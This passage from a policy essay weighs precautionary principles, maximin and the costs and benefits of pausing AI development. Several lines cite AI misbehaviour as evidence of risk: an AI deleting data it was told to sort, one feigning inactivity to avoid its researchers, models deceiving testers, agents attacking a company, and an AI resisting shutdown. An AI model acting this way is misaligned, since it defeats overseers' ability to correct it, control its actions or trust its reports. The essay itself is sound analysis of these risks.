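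They ask governments to be ready to change course, but one of their own proposals would be only partly reversible. They would cautiously encourage open releases, which help defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government that changed its mind could stop future releases but not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

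Resilience also depends on society surviving the shock. Narayanan and Kapoor expect stronger infrastructure to protect people from misaligned AI as well as from criminals. This is plausible unless the AI is far more capable than the people who built the defences, which is the case MIRI worries about.

### What changed in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's slow effect on jobs but thought AI's unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary rules on what companies may sell. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in May with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before harm has appeared, burdens companies for what other people do with their products, and bypasses the normal process of making laws.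 They demand stronger justification for more extraordinary measures. This position is softer than their 2024 principle, and they now say explicitly that precaution can be warranted.

They also concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. In 2025 they rejected export controls along with other nonproliferation measures, but they now describe chip controls as a modest step on which reasonable people can disagree.

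Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to restrictions still holds. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most, and a government that wanted a longer delay would have to control what people may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online shopping and banking possible. But a delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the federal government has done little to build resilience, so a country that rejected restrictions on their advice might end up with neither restrictions nor resilience.

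In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added a larger condition in July. He said their framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example because AI repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. The speed-up that Amodei already sees in AI research may be too small to count as such a break, but a government following Narayanan's advice would have to decide how large a speed-up would count.

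### When the evidence barely tilts

In an online debate, Matthew Barnett, who has written widely on the case for faster AI development, questioned whether people should prefer delay by default. His opponent had argued that they should, because a catastrophe would be so vast that even a small cut in its probability outweighs a few years of waiting. Barnett replied that if nobody has evidence about the values future AI will hold, those values might turn out better than human ones and delay could entrench the worse set, so pure ignorance supports speeding up as much as slowing down.

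He expected a supporter of delay to fall back on weak evidence, such as a 51 percent chance that delay is better than speed. He thought anyone who committed to a pause on such evidence would have to keep changing policy as fragile arguments came and went. He would decide by effects that people can judge with more confidence, mainly those on people alive today, and believed these favour going faster.

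Expected value doesn't support Barnett's argument about the 51 percent. If wrongly delaying and wrongly speeding up would be equally terrible, and delay has a 51 percent chance of being right, choosing delay lowers the expected loss by 2 percent of what is at stake. When that is humanity's future, 2 percent outweighs almost any ordinary drawback. Barnett's point about fragility is stronger, because switching policies is expensive and next month's evidence may point the other way. But going faster is also a policy, and the same fragile evidence bears on it. Ignoring the long-term effects amounts to assuming that they cancel out.

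His argument works best against people who argue only from our ignorance and the enormous stakes. Someone who cites models that deceive their testers, or agents that attacked another company, claims that the evidence leans towards danger by much more than two points.

### Estimating the risk from its parts

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied to the 2024 essay in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He thinks people can estimate the risk by splitting it into three parts that have precedents. The first is the chance that someone builds AI more capable than people in general, for which a forecaster can look at chess, Go, test scores and the recent pace of progress. The second is the chance that the AI's goals conflict with human interests. Tokson mentions one AI that deleted the data it had been told to sort quickly, and another that pretended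 to be inactive to avoid its researchers' attention. The third is the chance that humans then die out, for which he cites extinctions caused by invasive species and by humans. Multiplying the three gives the overall risk, if each estimate assumes the earlier steps have happened.

Tokson does not put numbers on the parts. Suppose one person gives them 80, 50 and 50 percent, for an overall risk of 20 percent, and another gives them 30, 10 and 10 percent, for an overall risk of 0.3 percent. Both could cite Tokson's precedents, yet their estimates differ by a factor of nearly 70. He has a good answer to the claim that history offers no guide, but not to the claim that the resulting figures are too unreliable for policy. Splitting the risk is still useful because it shows these two people that they disagree most about misalignment and its consequences, so they can look for evidence there.

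Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such surveys, partly because the researchers who answer may differ from those who do not. The results also depend on the question, and MIRI's policy team cites a question on which only 38 percent of experts put the chance that high.

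He is more convincing about the law. Governments already act on rough estimates about climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. If they could never base restrictions on beliefs that reasonable people reject, they would have to repeal much existing law. This is a serious problem for the principle in the 2024 essay, but not for the 2026 version, which requires only a stronger justification.

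Tokson is less fair when he suggests that his opponents want to wait for precise numbers, since they want governments to start on other measures at once. Although he appeals to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, he defends something far milder than a pause, a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models.

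### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In 2023, Scott Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the mistake of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. He accused the economist Tyler Cowen of making it in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that extinction was one distant possibility among many, and that people should therefore "take the plunge" with AI.

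Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens wanted, but few people would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. It wouldn't make sense to list a hundred things the aliens might do and give each a 1 percent chance, because a longer list would then make the danger look smaller. Past cases don't settle the matter either. About a hundred major inventions have not wiped out humanity, which suggests that AI is safe, but Alexander also counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and those cases suggest that AI is deadly.

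He concludes that people have to make a best guess, and his own at the time was 33 percent. For a claim about which someone knows nothing, he recommends 50 percent. That rule fails when there are three possible outcomes, such as extinction, survival under AI control and survival under human control, because giving each 50 percent adds up to 150 percent.

Cowen's argument, as Alexander presents it, commits the fallacy. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid it, because they do not infer that AI is safe. They largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments restricting freedom on the basis of those probabilities. Alexander's two incompatible sets of past cases support their complaint that nobody knows which past events to count. They come closest to the fallacy when they call restrictions unnecessary, because that requires some confidence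 that the danger is small or that other defences will work. Alexander's reply does not address their practical objection that limits on who can build AI would be hard to enforce, or Barnett's symmetry argument that ignorance gives no more support to hope than to fear.

### Belief and plausibility

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes two numbers, belief and plausibility, in addition to a single probability, to separate evidence from ignorance. Belief is how far the evidence supports an outcome, and plausibility is how far the outcome remains possible given the evidence against it.

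In CSET's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, they might say 1/3, the share of visible sides with a star. Their belief is 1/6, because they know of one star among six sides. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. The gap of 3/6 is due to ignorance. If they turn over one more side and find it blank, plausibility falls to 3/6 and the gap to 2/6. Once they have seen every side, belief and plausibility both equal the probability.

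To apply this to AI, a policymaker would ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and separately how strong the evidence is that it will not. If an expert answered "weak" to both, the policymaker would see a wide gap in the evidence, which would not be visible from a single guess of 20 percent.

What she should do about a wide gap depends on whether it affects her choice. Suppose the belief that a planned AI system is dangerous is 2 percent and the plausibility is 40 percent. With the invented costs used earlier (1,000 for a catastrophe, 200 for a pause and 5 for a test), the average losses at each end are:

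| Policy | 2 percent chance of danger | 40 percent chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on without testing | 20 | 400 |
| Pause now | 200 | 200 |
| Run a perfect test, and pause if it finds danger | 9 | 85 |
| Run a test that misses half of all dangers, and pause if it finds one | 17 | 245 |

If she has a perfect test, the gap doesn't matter, because testing first is best across the whole range. This is the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor look for. If she has only the weak test, she should test first when the danger is below 32.5 percent and pause at once when it is above, but the evidence doesn't show which is true. She can still adopt the measures that are worthwhile at both ends of the range, pay for research that might narrow the gap, and prepare to pause quickly.

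If she has to decide before the gap narrows, she cannot use the two numbers alone to determine whether to pause. Carrying on without testing has the highest loss in the table if the danger is 40 percent, so refusing to restrict anything until the evidence improves is not neutral either. She needs another rule for deciding what to do when she cannot say how likely the harm is.

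## What a precautionary principle can and cannot justify

Lawyers and philosophers have proposed many precautionary principles, which are rules for acting before anyone knows how likely a harm is. People usually summarize them as "better safe than sorry," but they differ greatly in how much they demand.

### The weak form and the strong form

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that governments following it may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is the weak form of the principle, which rules out one reason for inaction but leaves open which action to take.

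A stronger version comes from the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists held that whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) is stricter still. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites the charter's rule that an activity should not go ahead unless its potential harms are fully understood.

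Under the weak form, a legislator cannot reject safety tests, incident reports, tighter security for model weights or a pause just because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous. She can still reject a pause if its drawbacks outweigh the protection it gives. Supporters of a pause therefore need more than uncertainty to show that it would work well enough to justify those drawbacks.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the weak form is trivial, and wrote in "The Paralyzing Principle" (*Regulation*, 2002) that no reasonable person could object to it. But people have often ignored it, for example when they waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay comes close to breaking it, because it argues against restricting AI because nobody can defend a probability of extinction. Their later objection, that restrictions delay the spread of AI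 by only a few months, is compatible with the Rio rule, since a measure that barely works may not be cost-effective.

The strong form can support an unconditional pause, but how much it demands depends on the standard of proof. Developers would have to prove safety to some set standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that they would have to prove it with absolute certainty. As with safety cases, a very strict standard would for now amount to a pause. The two sides could also share the burden, with people who want regulation providing some evidence of a serious threat and developers required to disclose what they know about their systems. Putting some of the burden on developers gives them a reason to look for dangers they might otherwise prefer not to find, which is useful even if regulators never order a pause.

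### Maximin and its conditions

Some philosophers turn precaution into an exact rule by using maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Because maximin ignores probabilities, following it can be foolish. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin ranks the first option higher even if the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used conditions from John Rawls to limit maximin to cases where it makes sense. Probabilities must be unavailable or very unreliable, people must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes. The threats must also be realistic. His everyday example of justified precaution is buying insurance.

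The invented losses from earlier sections (1,000 for a catastrophe, 200 for a pause and 5 for a test) show why such limits matter. The last column gives each policy's largest regret, which is the most it could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight.

| Policy | Loss if the system is safe | Worst loss if it is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on without testing | 0 | 1,000 | 800 |
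| Pause now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Run a perfect test, and pause if it finds danger | 5 | 205 | 5 |
| Run a test that can miss dangers, and pause if it finds one | 5 | 1,005 | 805 |

Someone who follows maximin pauses at once, because a loss of 200 is slightly better than a loss of 205. To reduce the loss by 5 if the system is dangerous, they give up a perfect test that would probably spare them a much larger loss if it is safe. A rival rule, minimax regret, picks the policy with the smallest figure in the last column, which is the perfect test. If only the imperfect test is available, both rules favour an immediate pause. Supporters of minimax regret like that it gives some weight to lost benefits, while defenders of maximin reply that precaution means avoiding the worst case.

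AI seems to meet Gardiner's condition about unreliable probabilities, and the best arguments for this come from opponents of restrictions. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that extinction estimates are unreliable, they have helped to make the case for maximin. But a policymaker who thinks the danger lies between 2 and 40 percent knows much more than one who has no idea, and under maximin both would make the same decision. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes a milder approach, which is to decide as if the probabilities at the unfavourable end of the range were the true ones. The first policymaker would then act as if the danger were 40 percent, and would pause unless she had a very good test.

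The condition about gains is harder to meet. Supporters of a pause can say that life without superintelligence is tolerable and that most of the benefits would still arrive later, whereas extinction would end them. Some philosophers add that no gain, however large, can compensate for certain losses. But a person with a fatal illness might care a great deal about getting a cure five years sooner, and many people are in that position if Amodei is right about how fast AI could cure diseases. Ethics Unwrapped, a business-ethics programme at the University of Texas, concludes that nobody can now judge whether suffering AI's harms or losing its benefits would be worse. That is too pessimistic if the harm is extinction and the benefits are only delayed. A two-year pause meets this condition much better than a halt of several decades, during which many people alive today would die.

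Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, so carrying on fails that part of Gardiner's test. But maximin favors a pause only if the worst outcome of pausing is less bad. If a secret project might build superintelligence during the pause and lose control of it, the worst outcome is extinction either way and the two options tie. A pause might make extinction much less likely, but probabilities don't count under maximin. Anyone using maximin to defend a pause therefore has to claim that it would rule out extinction or that a secret project is not a realistic threat. Gloor, who reasoned with probabilities, could justify a pause that only cut the risk from 5 percent to 4.

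Gardiner restricts the rule to realistic threats because otherwise any imaginable disaster might block any policy. A realistic threat need not be likely. The philosopher Daniel Steel favours a version of the precautionary principle that applies when there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could lead to catastrophe. An argument from uncertainty therefore needs some account of how AI would cause harm, though not MIRI's confidence in every step. Bengio's description of an AI that resists being switched off might be enough, especially since researchers have seen models deceive people. If it is, Steel's rule requires phasing out the activity or restricting it significantly, so either a permanent halt or strict regulation would satisfy it.

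### What Tokson's use of maximin requires

Tokson uses maximin to argue for "meaningful regulation" rather than waiting. He defends California's SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction and does not discuss a pause. The bill would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm and to take reasonable care to prevent it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it about two weeks after Tokson's article appeared.

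A developer could take reasonable care and still lose control of a superintelligent system, so the worst outcome is the same with or without the bill, and strict maximin gives no reason to prefer it. Tokson's actual reason is that regulation is justified if it reduces a catastrophic risk. This is sensible, but it relies on at least a rough judgement of probability.

On a strict reading, which the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated as a rule in 2003, the principle removes every option with any chance of an outcome below a set level. If the level is set to rule out human extinction, the rule removes full-speed development, safety testing, SB 1047, conditional pauses, and any unconditional pause or halt that a secret project might defeat. Only a halt with perfect enforcement would be left, and even MIRI's draft treaty does not promise that. Strict maximin therefore requires far more than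 Tokson's modest bill, and possibly more than any government could do.

### When the precaution is dangerous too

Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it rules out both regulating and not regulating. He describes it as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation also creates such risks. A pause on AI, for example, could delay new medicines or let a more careless developer take the lead, so under the principle its supporters would first have to prove the pause safe.

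Defenders reply that Sunstein has chosen an unusually crude version of the principle. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the harms from acting and from not acting are seldom equally bad. This answers part of the objection. If only extinction counts as harm, the principle no longer forbids a pause for delaying medicines, though the delay may matter for other reasons. But the careless developer remains a problem, because the harm there is also extinction.

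Steel argues that a precaution must be proportionate to the threat. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains the two parts of proportionality, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not both recommend a precaution and recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheaper of two precautions when both pass the consistency test.

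Suppose that a plausible mechanism for extinction is enough evidence to justify precaution. This rule would apply to building superintelligence. But if a less careful country could plausibly take the lead and cause extinction while the United States paused alone, the same rule would count against the pause. Using the rule to justify the pause would then fail the test of consistency. Supporters could require stronger evidence for any threat, but this helps them only if the evidence that AI is dangerous is better than the evidence that the pause would backfire. They could also change the remedy to something like an international pause with inspections. That is more likely to pass the test, though a plausible way to cheat the inspectors would raise the same problem.

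Steel's principle also requires efficiency, so it favours testing and if-then commitments over a pause if they would meet the same safety target at a lower cost. Supporters of a pause therefore have to argue that these cheaper measures would fall short, and MIRI's case for a halt depends on the same premise. The economist Alan Randall would accept weaker evidence of a threat as grounds for a remedy that is likely to produce better evidence. This favours evaluations, and it favours a pause to the extent that researchers can learn from one.

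Sunstein himself accepts precaution against catastrophes. Druzin and colleagues point out that opponents of AI regulation cite his criticism of the precautionary principle but overlook his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which applies when people face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign it a probability. In such cases he favours a large margin of safety, achieved by the least costly means. His position is therefore fairly close to Steel's, and neither justifies a pause unless less costly protection is inadequate.

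### One model at a time

A government can apply a sound precautionary principle to every new AI model and still accept a large total risk. Thoma (2022) argues in *Time for caution* that risks usually become serious enough to trigger such principles only as they accumulate over time. Vredenburgh applies this problem to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*.

Suppose a government stops any model with at least a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A company builds 50 models in a row, each with a 0.2 percent chance of causing one if the earlier models have not. Every model is well below the limit, so the government permits them all. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5 percent. If five companies do the same, the chance is about 39 percent.

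A regulator who looks at a single model sees a tiny risk and perhaps a large benefit in medicine or public services. Vredenburgh thinks the principle may then even favour building the model. If the regulator looked at the whole series of models, she would probably see a reason for caution. The principle does not specify which view she should take. She may also not notice when the total risk passes the limit, because the limit is usually vague and no single model seems to push the total over it.

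Safety cases, licences and if-then commitments tend to judge one model at a time. A regulator could instead limit the total risk from a series of models. To keep the total for 50 models below 1 percent, each could have a risk of at most about 0.02 percent. But nobody can measure a risk that small, and nobody knows how many models there will be.

A tripwire based on capability solves part of the problem. If a rule applied only to models much more dangerous than the one before, a company could reach any level of danger in small steps. A tripwire is set at the same fixed level for every model, so small steps eventually reach it. But it still allows any number of models just below that level, each with some chance of causing a catastrophe that its tests did not predict.

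Some dangers come from the way many systems interact, and even a limit on each model's risk does not address them. Vredenburgh compares them to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually become more fragile until a shock makes many of them fail. If companies, armies and governments all come to depend on AI, a society could become fragile in the same way without any one model causing it. She suggests testing how well whole systems would withstand a shock, as central banks do.

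Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the wider view, given how they have handled climate change, but there is a good argument that they should. A legislature that passes a licensing law decides how regulators will treat every model the law covers, so it is choosing a policy for the whole series whether it means to or not. But it should then count the benefits of the series as well as the risks. Even if 50 models are too many, it does not follow that the government should stop before the next one.

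### How low the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price summed up another common idea about precaution in the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). The more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price was criticising a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Because wrongly dismissing the danger could do so much harm, he places a much heavier burden of proof on those who dismiss it than on those who raise it.

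His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the rockets might fail in the cold and recommended a delay, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100.

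The example supports stopping, but the engineers in that case knew they could launch on a warmer day. Another of Price's examples fits AI better at present. Emergency rooms try hard not to miss a heart attack, so many of the people they treat as possible cases turn out not to have had one. Doctors usually respond to chest pain by examining the patient, and they do not operate on everyone who might be ill. Similarly, a low bar for concern about AI justifies research and evaluations long before it justifies a pause.

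Price asks for attention to the danger, not a halt, but he also suggests a maximum acceptable risk that would be hard to meet without a halt. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and he offers this rate as a very crude upper limit for AI that threatens the species. The median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38 percent, is 38,000 times higher. The comparison is loose, because Price's figure is for a single flight and the forecast covers many decades of AI. Still, no developer could now show that a highly capable system met his limit, nor could any government show that a pause would bring the risk below it.

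### Does the law already require precaution?

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that governments already have a duty to regulate AI. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to public health, and think the alarm among leading AI experts is serious enough for it to apply. They also rely on the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and to people in other countries.

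Courts and human rights bodies have sometimes addressed such threats before they became certain or immediate. In a case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must guard against potential dangers from activities such as operating a waste site near people's homes. It would be odd if these duties did not cover a possible threat to everyone's life.

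The law is less settled than this argument requires. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that the precautionary principle still lacked an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof in the treaty before it. Druzin and colleagues concede that such a reversal lacks sufficient international support, but still write that governments should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their possible harms, including any threat to humanity's existence. Even this restriction would not stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

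If the duty exists, governments have some freedom in how to meet it. In past cases on dangerous activities, courts required governments to license and supervise the activity and to make its operators protect the public. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of AI regulation open, so their argument supports a duty to act but doesn't show that governments must impose a pause.

In law, precaution may be more useful as a defence for governments that choose to act. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's appeals body ruled that a country may base a health measure on a respected minority scientific opinion. A country that closed its market to unsafe AI, as Aguirre proposes, could try to use the same reasoning against a trade complaint.

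International judges have also linked precaution to cooperation. When Ireland objected to a British nuclear fuel plant in 2001, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered the two countries to exchange information about its risks and work out how to deal with them. A similar duty for AI would support talks on inspections and on how countries could slow down together. If those talks succeeded, a pause would be more likely to pass Steel's test, because each country would have less reason to fear that another was secretly continuing its work.

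## Whether a pause lowers the risk, and at what cost

A pause is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe, exceeds the loss from pausing. That is why Rohin Shah could say that his view of pausing did not depend on how hopeful he was about alignment. Someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk from 5 percent to 2 percent expects three times as much benefit as someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 95 percent to 94 percent.

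A pause can also raise the risk. Suppose the risk is 5 percent, and a pause would cut it to 2 percent if it held but raise it to 8 percent if it failed, perhaps because a reckless company carried on in secret. Since failure would add as much risk as success would remove, the pause needs a better than even chance of holding to be worthwhile, even if it has no other downsides. If its other downsides are as bad as one percentage point of risk, it needs a better than two in three chance.

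Shah's claim needs one qualification, because the size of the risk can affect how much a pause would lower it. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent can expect a pause to lower it by at most one percentage point. If a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk, it lowers a 50 percent risk by five percentage points but a 5 percent risk by only half a point.

### What researchers could do with the time

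Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Some of that reduction would need no new discoveries, because companies in a hurry neglect precautions they already know how to take. The risk would fall much further if researchers found a way to control a system far more capable than people, but nobody can say whether five years would be enough to find one.

The effect of a pause also depends on when it comes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AI of roughly human ability or beyond, and before they put it into wide use. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use it to help with their work. Shah preferred a later pause for a similar reason. But the dangerous system would already exist while researchers studied it,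 so someone could steal it or lose control of it.

Campaigning for a pause may change which safety research companies do. Shah feared that public pressure would push them towards work that looks good rather than the best alignment research, which is technical and hard to explain. He imagined the public turning against the use of human feedback to train models. Regulators might then make that method so burdensome that companies switched to AI that improves itself, which he thought would be much more dangerous. He works for one of these companies and believes they do the best alignment research, so he may give too much weight to harm done to their work. He also conceded that public pressure has the huge advantage of getting more done.

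### Overhang

During a pause, computing power and ideas may build up, creating what researchers call an overhang, and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Matthew Barnett, who argued against a long pause in the same 2023 debate as Shah, cited figures showing that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. He also cited one estimate that better image-recognition algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. If a two-year pause stopped large training runs but not these trends, the same money would buy about 11 times as much effective training at the end as at the beginning.

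Without the pause, companies would have made that progress in several steps, and people could have learned from each one. Bostrom also describes a more extreme case in which the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, by which point no government could control it.

Supporters of a pause can reply that the jump would take AI roughly to where it would have been anyway, and that researchers would have had two more years to prepare. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train larger models. Governments could raise the limit in stages, or restrict research on chips and algorithms too, as MIRI's treaty would. So an overhang defeats the case for a pause only if the suddenness of the jump adds more risk than the extra preparation removes.

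Shah thought overhang was less of a problem for a conditional pause, partly because he expected AI progress to be slower by the time one began. Amodei's claim that AI now speeds up its own development suggests that progress would instead be faster.

### Less careful rivals

A company or country that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. Suppose that a careful company would build superintelligence with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and that a pause would cut this to 2 percent. Suppose also that a rival has a 30 percent chance of getting there first during the pause, and that its system would carry a 15 percent risk. The overall risk with the pause is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 15 = 5.9 percent, compared with 5 percent without it. With these figures, the pause lowers the risk only if the rival's chance of overtaking is below about 23 percent.

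Someone who accepts MIRI's account has much less to fear from the rival, because if nearly everyone would fail, it hardly matters who builds the system first. Suppose the careful company's risk is 95 percent, a pause would cut it to 90, and the rival's risk is 97. With the same 30 percent chance of being overtaken, pausing lowers the overall risk from 95 percent to about 92. Shah strongly disagreed that superintelligence would almost surely kill everyone regardless of who built it, so he worried about rules that held back only the more careful companies.

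The danger from rivals is therefore a bigger problem for people who argue from uncertainty. They usually think a careful developer has a fair chance of success, so they have more to lose if a careless one takes over. They need a pause that binds rivals too, whereas someone confident of disaster might accept one that doesn't bind all of them.

A company with a clear lead can pause without being overtaken if it resumes when its rivals have nearly caught up. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. A government could make all the companies on its territory stop for longer. If it exempted national security, though, the work might move into military programmes with more interest in destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps worse alignment research.

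### Whether anyone can check

An international pause would cover foreign rivals, but each country would have a strong reason to cheat. Barnett compared the problem to tax havens. Most governments want a high minimum tax on capital, but they have failed to get rid of havens because any country that undercuts the others attracts capital. He thought secretly developing AI would bring much greater rewards, and might make one country richer than the rest of the world combined.

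He also expected cheating to get easier. In 2023, about 10²⁴ FLOP of computation cost around $1 million, and Barnett thought, based on estimates of the brain's computation, that this much computation might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. Even if a ban made computer hardware about ten times more expensive, a decade of ordinary progress in chips might bring the price back down. He concluded that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

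Shah agreed that a police state would be necessary if research and hardware kept improving. He thought governments could ban that progress instead, which seemed much easier than watching everyone on Earth. Such a ban would still restrict what people may publish, as MIRI's treaty would, because much algorithmic progress comes from small teams and their papers.

Short pauses are easier to check because they leave less time for training to become less expensive. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced as dangerous systems approached, the two governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres were idle. A small secret project could continue, but it would be unlikely to catch up in a few months. It might catch up over 20 years, so a longer pause is less likely to hold. Suspicion can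 also be dangerous, since one country might accuse another of cheating and start a conflict even if both had complied.

### A pause that never ends

In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through open-ended restrictions. Some research bans have been brief. Scientists stopped work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed it. But a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty banning them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month suspension of some nuclear power, which became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power altogether.

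Barnett expected a pause on AI to be extended by default. An AI might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely, so companies might be unable to prove a system safe for decades. Overhang would also make a pause harder to end, because the longer it lasted, the larger the jump in AI capabilities people would fear afterward. Bostrom adds that people can keep putting off something they intend to do, like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water. And if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

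Legislators could set an end date and require a new vote to extend the pause, which would put the burden on those who wanted to continue it. Such a rule would have helped little in the German case, where the government changed its policy. Barnett worries that a long pause would require a police state and that it would become permanent, but the first makes the second less likely, because most countries would probably abandon a pause that required a police state. Permanence is a more realistic danger if governments can maintain the pause by tolerable means. Shah thought even a permanent ban on AI need not end technological progress, because people could enhance human abilities or copy human minds into computers.

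Barnett wrote that he would accept a global police state if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence came close to showing that. The amount of coercion he would tolerate in a policy therefore depends on how confident he is that catastrophe is coming.

### Short pauses and long ones

People who agree that more time would help can still disagree about whether the first year of a pause would help more than the tenth. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, and a few months may be enough to correct careless mistakes. If so, a short pause would provide most of the benefit, with much less risk of cheating or of the pause becoming permanent.

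The opposite is true if people must solve several hard problems and failing at any one would be disastrous. Suppose there are five such problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved without a pause, and each decade of pause halves the chance that a given problem remains unsolved. The table shows the chance of solving all five.

| Length of pause | One particular problem solved | All five solved |
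|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | 3 percent |
| 10 years | 75 percent | 24 percent |
| 20 years | 88 percent | 51 percent |
| 30 years | 94 percent | 72 percent |

The second decade adds about half as much as the first for one problem, but more than the first for all five together, because solving one is of little use while the others remain. MIRI's hope of enhancing human intelligence also favours a long halt, since the enhanced children would need decades to grow up and a five-year pause would end before they could help.

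In the example, the problems are separate and solving four out of five counts as failure. In practice, one advance in interpretability might help with several problems, and partial success might still prevent the worst outcomes. People who expect superintelligence to expose any remaining flaw have reason to want a long halt, while those who expect each safeguard to help somewhat can reasonably prefer a short pause. The two groups can disagree even if they assign the same probability to catastrophe, because they have different accounts of how it happens.

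### What waiting costs the people alive today

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and objects to Stuart Russell's comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He asks when people alive today should want it launched, if they care about how long and how well they live. He deliberately leaves out future generations.

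His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

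A choice between now and never says little about a pause, so Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *d*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *d*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *s* the rate at which research reduces the risk. Waiting helps for as long as a year's research saves more expected life than that year's ordinary deaths take away. His solution amounts to launching once the remaining risk has fallen to

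(*d*₀ − *d*₁) / (*d*₀ + *s*).

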